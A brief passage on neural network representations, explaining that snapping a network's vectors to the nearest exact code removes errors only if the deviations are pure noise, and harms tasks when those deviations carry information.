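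The choice also affects how engineers would try to make a network more reliable. If its errors come from noise around an exact code, they could remove the errors by replacing each vector with the nearest one in the code. But if the deviations from the code also carry information, this correction would make the network worse at any task that uses that information.
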